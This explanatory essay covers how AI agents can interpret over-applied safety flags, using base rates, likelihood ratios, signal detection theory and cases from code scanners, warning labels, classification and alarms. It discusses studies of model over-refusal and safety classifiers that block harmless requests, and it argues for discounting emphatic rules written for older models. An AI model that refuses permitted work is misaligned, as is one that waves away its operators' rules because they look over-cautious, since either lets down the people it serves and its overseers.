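# How AI agents should interpret over-applied safety warnings and labels

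## What safety annotations are and when they are over-applied

A safety annotation is any mark on content, a tool or an action that signals danger, sensitivity or a prohibition. AI agents (language models that carry out tasks by calling tools) read these marks constantly, and many of them are on harmless things. How an agent should interpret them depends partly on statistics and partly on authority.

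Suppose a coding agent is about to merge a change into the shared code of a web application. An automated scanner flags the change as vulnerable because text typed by a user seems to go straight into a database query, which is how an attack called SQL injection starts. The agent knows that this scanner flags most changes, and that most of the flagged changes turned out to be fine. It can merge the change, look more closely or stop.

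GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026) describes much the same arrangement. GitHub scans code written by outside agents such as Claude and Codex, and the agent tries to fix any problems found before it finalises the pull request (the proposal to merge its code). The over-eager scanner is invented, though the invention is mild by the field's standards.

When a scanner marks a code change, the mark is a flag and the scanner is its issuer. An agent that merges the change anyway overrides the flag. An annotation is over-applied when its issuer attaches it to many cases that lack the danger it names.

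### The marks an agent meets

The scanner's flag is an alert, which is a detector's report on one particular case it has examined. Alerts increasingly come from AI as well as from fixed rules. GitHub's *Code scanning shows AI security detections on pull requests* (2026) announced AI-generated findings for programming languages that its rule-based scanner does not cover.

Sensitivity labels, such as "Confidential" or "Highly Confidential", show how sensitive a document is. According to Microsoft's training material, when Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office programs, drafts text from labelled files, it checks their labels and carries them over to the draft.

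Tool hints describe what a tool can do in general, regardless of how the agent intends to use it. The Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools, has four: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches into the outside world. A tool without annotations counts as potentially destructive by default. Many tool providers never fill in the hints, so a tool may be treated as potentially destructive even though nobody has judged whether it is.

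Developers also insert security warnings into the text a model reads. The software around an agent might add the same notice after every web page it fetches, whether the page contains a recipe or an attack, saying that the page is untrusted and may contain malicious instructions.

Emphatic instructions are a looser kind of safety annotation, because they often use capital letters instead of giving a reason. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* advises developers to soften phrases like "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when...", because Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 may react to them too readily. This advice concerns tool use in general, but prohibitions are also written in capitals. The guide gives the example "NEVER use ellipses" and recommends explaining instead that a speech engine will read the answer aloud and cannot pronounce them.

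Finally, some cues trigger a model's own refusals, so the model in effect issues the warning to itself. Declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) gives the example of a question about killing a Python process, which only means stopping a program. The paper also showed models sample refusals before giving them harmless queries. The models refused these queries too when the samples explicitly stated a refusal, but not when the samples gave only the reasons for refusing. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) isolates refusal cues by removing the harmful part of a request and keeping the rest.

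These marks differ in how closely the case was examined before they were attached. The scanner analyzed the code. Whoever wrote the tool hint knew the tool but not the specific call, and the notice under the recipe was added without any examination.

### Counting flags

Suppose the scanner reads 100 changes, of which 10 are vulnerable.

| | Vulnerable | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 54 | 63 |
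| Not flagged | 1 | 36 | 37 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all changes, flagged or not, that are vulnerable, which is 10 in 100. The hit rate, or recall, is the share of vulnerable changes that the scanner flags, 9 in 10. The false-positive rate is the share of safe changes that it flags, 54 in 90, or 60%. Precision is the share of flagged changes that are vulnerable, 9 in 63, or one in seven.

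So the agent's flagged change is probably safe. Its chance of being dangerous is one in seven, compared with one in ten for a change picked at random and one in 37 for an unflagged change. The likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false-positive rate. Here it is 1.5, which means a flag multiplies the odds of danger by 1.5.

Hit rate and false-positive rate describe the scanner, but precision also depends on how much of the code is vulnerable. If the same scanner checks 100 changes and 50 are vulnerable, it will flag 45 of those and 30 of the safe ones, so precision rises from 14% to 60%. A benchmark's precision figure therefore depends on its mix of samples. AWS's *The state of AI for security* tested 12 AI models on code samples, about half of them vulnerable. With a plain prompt, Claude Opus 5 flagged 94.8% of the vulnerable samples and 41.5% of the safe ones, so about 70% of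 its flags were correct. If one in ten samples were vulnerable, the same rates would make only about 20% correct.

The term "false positive rate" can also mislead. *RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026), a benchmark of code scanners, cites a security firm's report of a "99.5% false positive rate" for one type of finding in Python web applications. *SastBench* (Feiglin and Dar, 2026) gives the same figure as the share of flagged cases that were false. That share is the complement of precision (54 in 63, or 86%, in the table above) and does not measure how much safe code the scanners left alone.

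Real scanners do about as badly as the invented one. According to Pellew and Raza, evaluations by the US standards agency NIST found that 8 to 30% of tool warnings were relevant to security, depending on the language and the tool. In its report, the security firm classed 91% of 2,166 findings as noise. Pellew and Raza disclose that they sell a scanner, which gives them some reason to emphasize other scanners' faults, but they did not produce the NIST range. Sun and Yao (2026), in *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades*, describe the same pattern for both commercial and open-source scanners that probe running websites.

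### False, inflated or beside the point

People complain of "too many warnings" in at least three situations, and the reader of a flag should respond differently in each.

The flag may often be false, meaning that the danger it names is absent. Pellew and Raza reviewed existing applications by hand and labelled 120 pieces of code that look suspicious but are safe. In one, a login function passes user input to a database library in a way that looks like SQL injection, but the library automatically keeps the input apart from the command, so an attacker gains nothing. In AWS's test, the models under a plain prompt flagged between 41% and 99% of the safe samples. AWS had removed every sample that models found easy, so these rates apply to code designed to deceive and would be too high for everyday code. When a flag is often false, an agent should check the code itself, which takes about a minute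 for the login function.

Alternatively, the whole scale may have crept upward, so that the grade overstates a real danger. Copilot's labels show how this can happen without anyone making a mistake. A draft that draws on several files takes the highest label among them, and an inherited label replaces a lower one, even one that a person chose, but never a higher one. A proposal that borrows one bland paragraph from a "Highly Confidential" analysis therefore becomes "Highly Confidential", and so does the next document that borrows from the proposal. In the scanner case, the equivalent is an issuer that rates nearly every finding "critical". The agent needs to know how this issuer uses its grades, and examining the code will not help much because the problem it flags is real. If the issuer's "critical" findings are usually worse than its "high" ones, the agent can still rank them and read every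 grade a step lower. It can't do this once every finding has the top grade.

A flag can also be true but irrelevant to the decision. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from the US government's patient-safety programme, reports that the vast majority of alerts from computerised prescribing systems are clinically inconsequential. Among other fixes, it suggests feeding kidney test results into the system, so that a warning about a drug that can damage the kidneys appears only for patients at high risk. The warning is true for other patients too, but gives their doctors no reason to prescribe differently. In the coding case, the scanner might correctly report an old vulnerability in a function that the change merely renames. Someone should fix it, but holding back the merge protects nobody. Likewise, when a user asks an agent to clear out old files, the "destructive" hint on the deletion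 tool is accurate but adds nothing to the request, and it matters far more which files are on the list.

Whether a flag is false or irrelevant depends on what it means. AWS included 2,707 samples of code that could let an attacker send requests to internal servers, although in some set-ups a network rule blocks the route. When the route is blocked, the flag is true but may be irrelevant if it means "this pattern is present", and it is false if it means "an attacker can exploit this system". Scanner output rarely makes clear which meaning applies, so an agent has to work that out before it can place the case in the table.

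### Why a general change of caution does not help

Over-applied annotations invite two opposite failures, and one is ignoring them. PSNet reports that clinicians override most prescribing warnings, including "critical" warnings of severe harm, a habit known as alarm fatigue. In one hospital, a teenager received 38 times the proper dose of an antibiotic, in large part because colleagues had told the prescribing doctor to "just ignore the alerts". *QASecClaw* (2026), which proposes using AI agents to filter scanner findings, describes the same risk in software, where developers who keep seeing false warnings may skip the scanner's output and let real flaws reach users.

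The other failure is to obey every flag without checking it. An agent that stops at every flag in the table holds up 54 safe changes to catch 9 vulnerable ones. If it rewrites the flagged code instead, as an agent told to clear all findings might, it alters 54 pieces of working code and may break some of them. The result still wouldn't be safe, because one vulnerable change had no flag.

Telling the agent to be more or less cautious does not improve its discrimination, the ability to treat dangerous and safe cases differently. Suppose the agent cannot tell one flag from another and is told to relax. If it stops at only a third of the flags, more or less at random, it holds back about 3 vulnerable changes and 18 safe ones. It still stops six safe changes for every vulnerable one, but it now merges 7 vulnerable changes instead of 1. Suppose instead that it reads the code behind every flag,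 recognises 45 of the 54 safe changes as safe, and wrongly clears one of the 9 vulnerable ones. It then holds back 8 vulnerable changes and only 9 safe ones because its discrimination has improved.

Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists use to study perception, measures the two things separately:

- discrimination: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-positive rate)
- criterion: c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-positive rate)]

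Here z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A lower criterion means raising the alarm, or refusing, more readily.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied these measures to 13 models. They kept the users' requests fixed and varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Every model was readier to refuse under prompts that stressed refusing, where the criterion averaged 0.30, than under prompts that stressed answering, where it averaged 0.55. Discrimination changed much less, and in no consistent direction across models. With d′ held at 2.4, close to the averages for both kinds of prompt, that difference in criterion raises correct refusals from about 74 to 82% and false refusals from about 4 to 7%. Clearer instructions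 also made models refuse more, but didn't reliably help them tell safe requests from unsafe ones. Nearly all of these data come from ten open-weight models, because the three frontier models were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each. Refusing a request is also a different task from judging a scanner's flag.

The same separation appears when models decide whether to act at all. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared two small models on a test of when to call a tool. The models were about equally good at telling when a call was needed (balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64), but one rarely made the call, even when it should have, and the other made it on most examples. The researchers then shifted several models' readiness to act. Accuracy rose in models that had been too reluctant and fell in those that had been too willing. A general shift can therefore help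 when an agent's threshold is badly set for its work, but it reduces one kind of error while increasing the other.

Overall scores can hide this. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) points out, for the inspection of damaged buildings, that if a test contains many dangerous cases, warning more readily can raise accuracy even when the ability to tell dangerous cases from safe ones stays the same or gets worse.

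AWS tried a prompt that asks for proof of an exploit, which is more specific than asking for general caution. With this prompt, GPT-5.4's false-positive rate fell from 81% to 10%, but the share of real vulnerabilities it missed rose from 1.5% to 34%. By the formula above, its discrimination improved somewhat, from about 1.3 to 1.7, while Claude Opus 5's fell from about 1.8 to 1.6. Asking for proof is sensible, but it won't teach a model to tell a working safeguard from a broken one if the model can't already do so.

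Separating harmful requests from benign ones more accurately usually requires improving the detector or looking more closely at the case. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an improvement to a detector. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a filter that deliberately blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. It later rewrote the filter's rules to exempt benign uses in detail and retrained it, which cut these diversions by about 85%. A laxer threshold could have achieved the same cut, so the better evidence of improvement is Anthropic's check that the new filter still generally flags harmful and dual-use requests, although the announcement doesn't say how many it misses.

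## Why warnings and labels get over-applied

Anthropic launched its first biology filter for Claude Fable 5 knowing that it would block many harmless questions. An issuer can over-apply a warning on purpose and for good reason. It has to decide whether to warn before anyone knows if a case is dangerous, and missing a dangerous case may be far worse for it than flagging a harmless one.

### The issuer's threshold

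Let F be the issuer's cost for a false alarm and M its cost for a miss. If a case has probability p of being dangerous, flagging it costs (1 − p) × F on average, and leaving it unflagged costs p × M. Flagging is cheaper when p × M exceeds (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

p > F / (F + M)

When missing a danger is as bad as flagging something harmless, the issuer should flag anything that is more likely dangerous than safe. When a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it should flag anything with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous. When a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold drops to about 0.1%, and about 999 in 1,000 of the cases that barely exceed it are harmless.

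The table applies two of these thresholds to 20,000 code changes, for an imaginary issuer that estimates every chance correctly.

| Chance of being vulnerable | Changes | Vulnerable | Flagged at 0.1%? | Flagged at 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 10,000 | 5 | No | No |
| 0.2% | 8,000 | 16 | Yes | No |
| 2% | 1,500 | 30 | Yes | No |
| 30% | 500 | 150 | Yes | Yes |

At the 0.1% threshold, the issuer flags 10,000 changes, of which 196 are vulnerable, so 98% of its flags are false alarms. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad for the issuer as a false alarm, this threshold is still better than the 10% one. Its 9,804 false alarms and 5 misses are as bad as 14,804 false alarms, while the 10% threshold's 350 false alarms and 51 misses are as bad as 51,350.

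Misses and false alarms may affect the team that reads the flags quite differently from the issuer. If a miss is only nine times as bad for the team as a false alarm, the long list does it as much harm as 9,849 false alarms, and the short list only as much as 809. The team is therefore right to find the scanner a nuisance, even though the issuer made no mistake in its reasoning.

A flood of false flags is therefore no proof of carelessness. It becomes a problem when F leaves out costs that fall on readers. Robinson, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2019), in *Efficient Warnings, Not “Wolf or Puppy” Warnings*, add up those costs for a warning on a consumer product:

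T = B<sub>N</sub>m₁ + W<sub>N</sub>m₂ + B<sub>P</sub>m₃ + W<sub>P</sub>m₄

T is the warning's total net benefit, and each m is the number of people in a group. Only the first term is a gain, because the first group would be better off without the product and gives it up, as intended. The second group would also be better off without it but keeps using it and worries more. The third group gives up a product that was good for them, and the fourth is right to keep using it but also worries more.

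The third can be large. In 2001 US regulators advised women of childbearing age to avoid fish that is high in mercury. Households at risk cut back on fish in general, so they got less of its healthy fats as well as less mercury. One analysis that Robinson and colleagues cite estimated the resulting health loss at about $30 per household, whereas switching to low-mercury fish would have produced a gain of $587. An issuer that doesn't bear such losses has little reason to count them, and will set its threshold for warning too low for everyone else.

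### Fear of lawsuits

Proposition 65, which California's voters passed in 1986, requires businesses with ten or more employees to warn people before exposing them to significant amounts of certain chemicals. The state lists more than 800 that cause cancer or reproductive harm. For a carcinogen, the duty to warn begins at an exposure that would give one person in 100,000 cancer over a lifetime. Smoking is more than 10,000 times riskier, according to Robinson and colleagues. The same warning can therefore cover very different levels of risk, even when businesses apply it as the law intends.

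Many businesses apply these warnings far more widely. In its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2024), the state's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA), which writes the warning rules, responds to companies and trade associations that objected to a reform of the labels. The California Chamber of Commerce told OEHHA that businesses basically have to warn to avoid lawsuits, even when they think the exposure is too small to require it. The American Herbal Products Association added that some manufacturers warn because they are unsure or would rather not test their products.

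Businesses over-apply warnings because labels cost little compared with lawsuits. A retailer with about 100,000 labelled items in its online shop estimated that rewording all the warnings would cost $192,000, or just under $2 each. If adding a label costs about as much and a lawsuit costs, say, $20,000, the label pays for itself once the chance of a suit exceeds about 1 in 10,000. That chance may have little to do with the chance of cancer, since private parties can sue over a missing warning and a business may settle even if nobody has measured the exposure.

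A liability notice therefore appears in nearly every case, so it provides almost no evidence about any one of them. Suppose businesses label 95% of the products that need a warning and 90% of those that don't. The likelihood ratio is 1.06, so seeing the label should barely change a shopper's belief about whether the product needs a warning. Shoppers may not read it that way, however. In a 1988 survey that Robinson and colleagues describe, 35% of respondents placed a product with such a label between one and five packs of cigarettes on a scale of risk.

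A shopper can't infer much from a missing label either, because the state exempts natural carcinogens in food, such as the aflatoxins in peanuts. Similarly, when an agent finds the same security notice under every web page, the notice may be a sound general reminder, but it gives the agent no reason to suspect one page more than another.

California's reform tries to discourage needless warnings. When OEHHA rewrote the rules in 2016, it required the full-length warning to name at least one chemical. It also allowed a "short-form" warning of two to five words that named none, which it meant for very small packages. Businesses then used the short form on all kinds of products, including large ones with plenty of room. OEHHA concluded from businesses' comments that they liked the short form because they could put it on everything without investigating. The agency often cannot tell a worried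 caller why a product has the label.

The new short form must also name a chemical. One permitted version, quoted in Foley & Lardner's *Prop 65*, is "Can expose you to [name of chemical], a carcinogen", followed by a web address. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the change took effect on January 1, 2025, and businesses may keep using the old form until January 1, 2028.

In the formula, the reform leaves M unchanged and raises F, because a business now has to find out which chemical it is warning about. Businesses' earlier switch to the short form suggests that this burden matters to them. But one commenter predicted that companies will avoid it by assuming the worst and naming a chemical that the product may or may not contain. As evidence that names help, OEHHA cites a study in which 66% of respondents found warnings with a chemical name more helpful, but the study doesn't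 test whether businesses will warn less. The reform does help readers, because they can look up a named chemical, just as they can check a line of code named in a scanner's flag.

### Careers and secrecy

Government officials over-classify documents for a more personal reason. *Statement of Elizabeth Goitein* (2023), testimony to a US Senate committee, counts three things as over-classification: marking information that needs no protection, marking it at too high a level, and keeping it marked after the need for protection has passed. Goitein works for the Brennan Center for Justice, which campaigns against excessive secrecy, but much of her evidence comes from officials and government commissions.

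Her examples include a Navy report on shark attacks that stayed classified until 1958, although it reprinted a 1916 article from the *Brooklyn Museum Quarterly*. In 2006 an American diplomat described a typical wedding in Dagestan, with its receptions for the two families, and the paragraph was marked "Confidential", a label for information whose release could damage national security.

Estimates of the extent vary a good deal:

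- Rodney McDaniel, executive secretary of the National Security Council under President Reagan, thought that only 10% of classification protected legitimate secrets.
- A senior Defense Department official in the George W. Bush administration put over-classification at 50%.
- A Defense Department task force reported in 1970 that the volume of classified scientific and technical information could profitably fall by as much as 90%.

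These are insiders' impressions, and an audit gives a lower figure. Official auditors sampled records that agencies had withdrawn from public access at the National Archives. They judged 24% of the withdrawals clearly inappropriate and another 12% questionable, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Archive Audit Suggests Overclassification is Rampant*. The sample consisted of historical documents, so the share for new ones could be higher or lower.

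The Defense Department's inspector general found "classification discrepancies" in 70% of the documents reviewed, but these were procedural faults such as faulty markings, so the figure doesn't measure over-classification. The federation's *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* points out that there is no generally accepted definition of over-classification, which makes any single percentage doubtful.

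The incentives to over-classify are less doubtful. An official who fails to protect sensitive information risks severe punishment, while according to Goitein nobody has ever faced serious consequences for classifying too much. The penalties for over-classification have grown on paper since the Nixon administration and now cover even negligent cases, but agencies have no regular way to detect it, and in 2017 almost a quarter of them skipped the document reviews that the rules require. A former intelligence officer admits in The Bulwark's *The Practical Perils of Overclassification* to disciplining people who mishandled documents, even by accident, but never anyone who over-classified them.

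The stamp also costs no money. *A Proposal to Reduce Government* (2015) argues that officials and agencies overuse classification, as people overuse other free goods, because no price discourages them. With F at zero, the formula gives a threshold of zero, so any possibility of harm justifies the stamp.

F is sometimes negative, because the stamp benefits the official whether or not the contents are dangerous. Classifying by rote is faster than reviewing carefully. A retired intelligence official recalled that unclassified papers sank to the bottom of the pile, so a high marking got the author noticed. Agencies have used markings to keep rivals out of their business, and officials have used them to hide embarrassing facts. In 1947 an Atomic Energy Commission memo ordered staff to classify papers on radiation experiments with human beings if they might cause bad publicity or lawsuits.

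Markings then multiply as people copy them. In 2017 US officials made more than 50,000 original classification decisions and nearly 50 million "derivative" ones, in which people carry an existing marking into a new document. They are supposed to follow guides rather than use their own judgement, but the guides can run to hundreds of pages and some are very vague. Copilot's labels spread in much the same way when a draft inherits the highest label among its sources.

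A reader should therefore ask who first chose the marking, and what that person stood to gain or lose. A "Secret" stamp copied from a twenty-year-old file is weak evidence that disclosing the text it marks would do harm today. The stamp is stronger evidence when an official can say what damage disclosure would cause. The rules require classifiers to be able to describe that damage, but not to write it down. Even when the evidence is weak, an agent does not have permission to share the document, because a classification is also an order not to disclose it.

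### Devices set never to miss

Hospital heart monitors have a low alarm threshold that was set in good faith. Pelter and Drew (2015) write in *Harm From Alarm Fatigue* that manufacturers "never want to miss an important arrhythmia", so the monitors catch nearly all dangerous heart rhythms but also sound for many harmless ones. In Pelter and Drew's own study of intensive care, 88.8% of the rhythm alarms they checked were false.

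Manufacturers of heart monitors have good reason to set sensitive default alarm limits, because a patient may die if the monitor misses an emergency, while nurses deal with the false alarms. Hospitals then often leave the default limits in place for everyone. If the alarm sounds at 130 heartbeats a minute and a patient being treated for an irregular rhythm averages 135, it will sound almost all day.

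Unlike a Proposition 65 notice, though, these alarms depend on a measurement of the patient. A heart rate of 180 is further past the limit than one of 131, and will usually be more worrying. Silence is also informative because the device misses so little, provided it is working. A reader can recover much of the information lost to the low threshold by checking the score behind the flag and raising the cut-off to suit how harmful missed problems and false alarms are in their own setting. In the table above, a team that sees each change's estimated chance can start with the 500 changes at 30% and leave the 8,000 at 0.2% for later. If the scanner reports only "flagged", the team can't use its output to rank the changes.

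The false alarms also tend to have identifiable causes. One patient produced 45% of all the rhythm alarms in the study, mostly because the monitor was reading a weak electrical signal and failed to count heartbeats. Pelter and Drew recommend looking for an electrode position with a stronger signal in such a case. They also suggest that monitors check an apparent cardiac arrest against blood pressure, which would drop at once if the heart had stopped. When one coding pattern sets off most of a scanner's flags, an agent can similarly find out why and look for a second sign that would be present only if the danger were real.

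AI safeguards can have similarly cautious thresholds. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* tells developers that harmless cybersecurity work and beneficial life sciences work may trigger the model's safety classifiers, and explains how to automatically route declined requests to another model.

### Emphasis written for older models

Emphasis builds up in prompts. A developer whose model keeps skipping a tool can easily add "CRITICAL" or "MUST" to the instruction, and has little reason to remove the word once the model complies. The next model may respond quite differently to the same prompt.

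Developers wrote such phrases to stop earlier models from underusing their tools, and Anthropic now advises softening them for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. It gives similar advice about telling Opus 4.6 to use a tool "if in doubt" and about prompts that urge a model to be thorough. Claude Opus 5 already checks its work well, so verification instructions carried over from older prompts can make it check too much.

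Anthropic asks developers to assume that advice naming a model was measured on that model, and to test it before applying it to another. Its guidance on capital letters is not a general rule against them, and its own sample prompts still use them, including an instruction that the model "MUST read the file before answering".

Thariq Shihipar's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (Anthropic, July 2026) is about rules and constraints more than typography. Anthropic removed over 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Many of the old rules were meant to prevent worst cases, such as deleted files, and Shihipar concedes that this strong guidance "might not always be true".

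Under one such rule, the agent was to write no comments in code by default, and never more than one short line. Anthropic knew this was wrong for some users and some very complex code, but accepted those errors because older models would otherwise have written many incorrect comments. This is the same trade-off between false alarms and misses that the formula describes. The new prompt has an instruction to write code that resembles the code around it. Shihipar also found requests in which one instruction left documentation to the agent's judgement and another was "DO NOT add comments". Claude could usually work out what the user wanted, but had to think harder.

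Anthropic warns that skills (reusable files of instructions) written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and can make its output worse. The software developer Willison also notes that long lists of "don't do X" instructions can make the latest models' results worse.

None of this shows that safety rules have become unnecessary. Coding evaluations mostly measure code quality and might miss a rise in rare accidents, such as a deleted file. Anthropic makes an exception for "highly important areas" when it advises against constraining skills too tightly. It also still offers developers a prompt that makes Opus 4.6 ask before destructive actions, because without guidance the model might delete files or overwrite shared work.

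Emphasis in an old instruction reflects the model its author was struggling with. An agent that reads "NEVER edit the settings file" should take the instruction seriously but give the capitals little weight as a sign of how dangerous an edit would be. It should try to work out what the author was worried about, which a stated reason explains far better than emphasis does. If no reason is given, the file's history may help, since a line from 2024 was written for a model that needed more emphasis.

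## How much a flag tells an agent

An agent that knows an issuer over-applies its flags still has to work out how far to discount them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the size of the discount:

odds of danger after the flag = odds of danger before it × likelihood ratio

Odds compare dangerous cases with safe ones, so a 10% chance of danger means odds of 1 to 9. To turn odds back into a chance, divide the first number by the sum of both. With h for the hit rate and f for the false-positive rate, the likelihood ratios are:

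- for a flag: h / f
- for the absence of a flag: (1 − h) / (1 − f)

The second ratio is the share of dangerous cases that the issuer fails to flag divided by the share of safe cases that it correctly leaves unflagged. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of danger, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

The invented scanner's flag has a ratio of 1.5, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into 1.5 to 9, the same one-in-seven chance found by counting. A missing flag has a ratio of 10% / 40%, or 0.25. A missing flag therefore changes the odds more than a flag does, by a factor of 4 rather than 1.5.

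The false-positive rate alone limits how much a flag can tell an agent. No issuer can flag more than 100% of dangerous cases, so a flag's likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1 / f, where f is the false-positive rate. If an issuer flags half of all safe cases, its flag can at most double the odds of danger, however alarming the wording. An agent can use this limit without knowing what share of dangerous cases the issuer flags.

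### The AWS Deception Benchmark

AWS's Deception Benchmark, a test of 12 models, gives both rates for real detectors. It has 14,822 code samples in 16 programming languages, and 9,695 of the samples count towards the score. In 6,988 of these, a small fix separates a vulnerable version from a safe one that looks just as suspicious. In the other 2,707, the answer depends on where the code runs. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test* that the task is hard because a model has to understand both the code and the protections around it.

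Each model judged the samples under two prompts. With the direct prompt, the models raised many false alarms but missed at most 5.2% of the vulnerable samples. With the prompt that asks for proof of an exploit, they flagged 10 to 64% of the safe samples and missed 7 to 44% of the vulnerable ones. AWS's minimum standard for production use is that both error rates are below 10%, and no model met it with either prompt.

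Suppose an agent has 10,000 changes to merge and 2% of them, or 200, are vulnerable. The table shows three of the benchmark's results applied to these 10,000 changes.

| Model and prompt | Changes flagged | Ratio for a flag | Chance if flagged | Ratio for no flag | Chance if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, direct | 9,263 | 1.07 | 2.1% | 0.12 | 0.24% |
| Claude Opus 5, direct | 4,257 | 2.3 | 4.5% | 0.09 | 0.18% |
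| GPT-5.4, proof of exploit | 1,123 | 6.6 | 12% | 0.37 | 0.76% |

GPT-5.6 Sol flags 99.1% of vulnerable code and 92.5% of safe code, so the likelihood ratio for a flag is 0.991 / 0.925, or about 1.07. If code has a 2% chance of being vulnerable, a flag raises that to about 2.1%, so an agent learns almost nothing from it. When the model doesn't flag the code, the ratio is 0.009 / 0.075, or 0.12, and the chance drops to about 0.24%.

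GPT-5.4's flag is much more informative. With the proof-of-exploit prompt, it has the highest ratio of the 24 combinations of model and prompt, and it raises the chance that a change is vulnerable from 2% to about 12%. More than seven in eight flagged changes are still fine. If the model doesn't flag a change, the chance falls only to about 0.8%, because the model misses a third of the vulnerable changes.

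Claude Opus 5 with the direct prompt is the most useful of the three for clearing changes. It leaves 5,743 unflagged, more than half of the total, and only about 10 of those are vulnerable. GPT-5.6 Sol clears just 737. The best detector for confirming a danger may therefore be a poor one for ruling it out, and an agent should know which it needs. Whether a 12% chance justifies holding back a merge depends on how bad it would be to delay a safe change or merge a vulnerable one.

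These ratios come from models that answered in a single pass, without tools or a chance to try the attack. AWS did not measure purpose-built systems that check their findings in several steps, and these may do better. AWS also designed the safe samples to deceive the models, so false alarms should be rarer on everyday code. If GPT-5.6 Sol flagged only 10% of everyday safe changes and still caught 99.1% of the vulnerable ones, its flag would raise the chance that a change is vulnerable from 2% to about 17%.

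The 2% is an assumption too, and a reasonable figure depends on the kind of change. An agent should start with a higher figure for a new login page than for a renamed variable. *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI-written code passes the security firm Veracode's tests only 56% of the time. If 44% of a batch of code were vulnerable, code flagged by GPT-5.4 would have an 84% chance of containing a real flaw, and unflagged code would still have a 23% chance. A security test probably invites more mistakes than ordinary work does, so 44% is likely too high for most merges.

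### When there is no flag

An over-applied flag tends to carry little information when it is present and a lot when it is absent. This is because the risks in the flagged and unflagged groups, weighted by group size, must average out to the base rate. GPT-5.6 Sol flags about 93% of the changes, so the risk in the flagged group has to stay close to the 2% base rate. The unflagged 7% can be much safer than average because a group that small has little effect on the overall rate.

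Over-application does not guarantee that a missing flag is informative, however. An issuer that flags 93% of changes at random has a ratio of 1 both for flags and for their absence, so neither changes the odds of danger. A missing flag is informative only if the issuer leaves a much smaller share of dangerous cases unflagged than of safe ones. At the imagined rates of 95% and 90% for California's liability labels, a missing label halves the odds. That is a larger change than the label itself produces, but far smaller than the eightfold drop when GPT-5.6 Sol leaves a change unflagged.

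The ratio for a missing flag is also uncertain, because it depends on a small miss rate that is hard to measure. GPT-5.6 Sol's miss rate of 0.9% amounts to about 45 samples out of roughly 5,000. Several reviewers independently checked each of AWS's labels, disputed samples went into the unscored pool, and a human review of 100 scored samples found no errors. But AWS's stated limit still allows independent reviewers to contest just under 3% of the samples. If the true miss rate were 2%, the ratio for a missing flag would more than double to 0.27, and an unflagged change would have a 0.54% chance of being vulnerable, while the ratio for a flag would hardly change.

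A detector can only clear code it has examined. If a scanner doesn't support the language a file is written in, the absence of a warning is no evidence that the file is safe. A detector that searches a whole project may also miss far more than one that judges a single piece of code.

Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports a test by the company Echo. Three AI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, searched the same three open-source projects for vulnerabilities with the same tools. They produced 446 findings, which Echo reduced to 121 distinct potential issues by removing repeats, false positives and other invalid reports. Of these, 100 came from only one model, 20 from two, and one from all three.

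By these counts the average model found about 48 of the 121, or 39%. The true share could be lower, since all three models may have missed some flaws, or higher, if some of the potential issues turn out to be harmless. Either way, the average model missed a far larger share than the 0.9% that GPT-5.6 Sol missed when AWS put each sample in front of it. A scanner that checks a specific function and finds nothing therefore gives much stronger evidence that the function has no flaw than one that goes through the whole repository and doesn't mention it.

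### Why rare dangers keep precision low

A flag from GPT-5.4 multiplies the odds that a change is unsafe by more than six, but most of the changes it flags are still safe. This is common when the danger is rare, even with excellent detectors. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) made this point about collision warnings for drivers. A system can detect nearly every impending crash and rarely sound when there is no danger, but only a small proportion of its alarms will be real because drivers are so rarely about to crash.

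Collision warnings in cars show how small the chance can be that an alert precedes a collision. Smith and Zhang (2004), in *SAfety VEhicles using adaptive Interface Technology (Task 9)*, cite an estimate that a driver has a rear-end collision about once in 25 years. In a field test, the first 15 drivers got about 1.5 alerts an hour. At those rates, someone who drives an hour a day would hear nearly 14,000 alerts for each collision. Some would be useful warnings about near misses, but Smith and Zhang expect unwarranted alerts to outnumber warranted ones by several orders of magnitude. Even a system that met the design guideline they quote, less than one nuisance alert a week, could produce almost 1,300 nuisance alerts per collision.

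Such an alert is still informative. The same 25 years of driving contain about 6.6 million five-second intervals, only one of which has a collision. If the system catches that collision, the chance of a crash in the few seconds after an alert is about 1 in 14,000, nearly 500 times the usual 1 in 6.6 million. GPT-5.6 Sol's flag has far higher precision, at 2.1%, but hardly changes the odds. Low precision can mean that the detector is poor or that the danger is rare, and an agent needs the likelihood ratio or the base rate to tell which.

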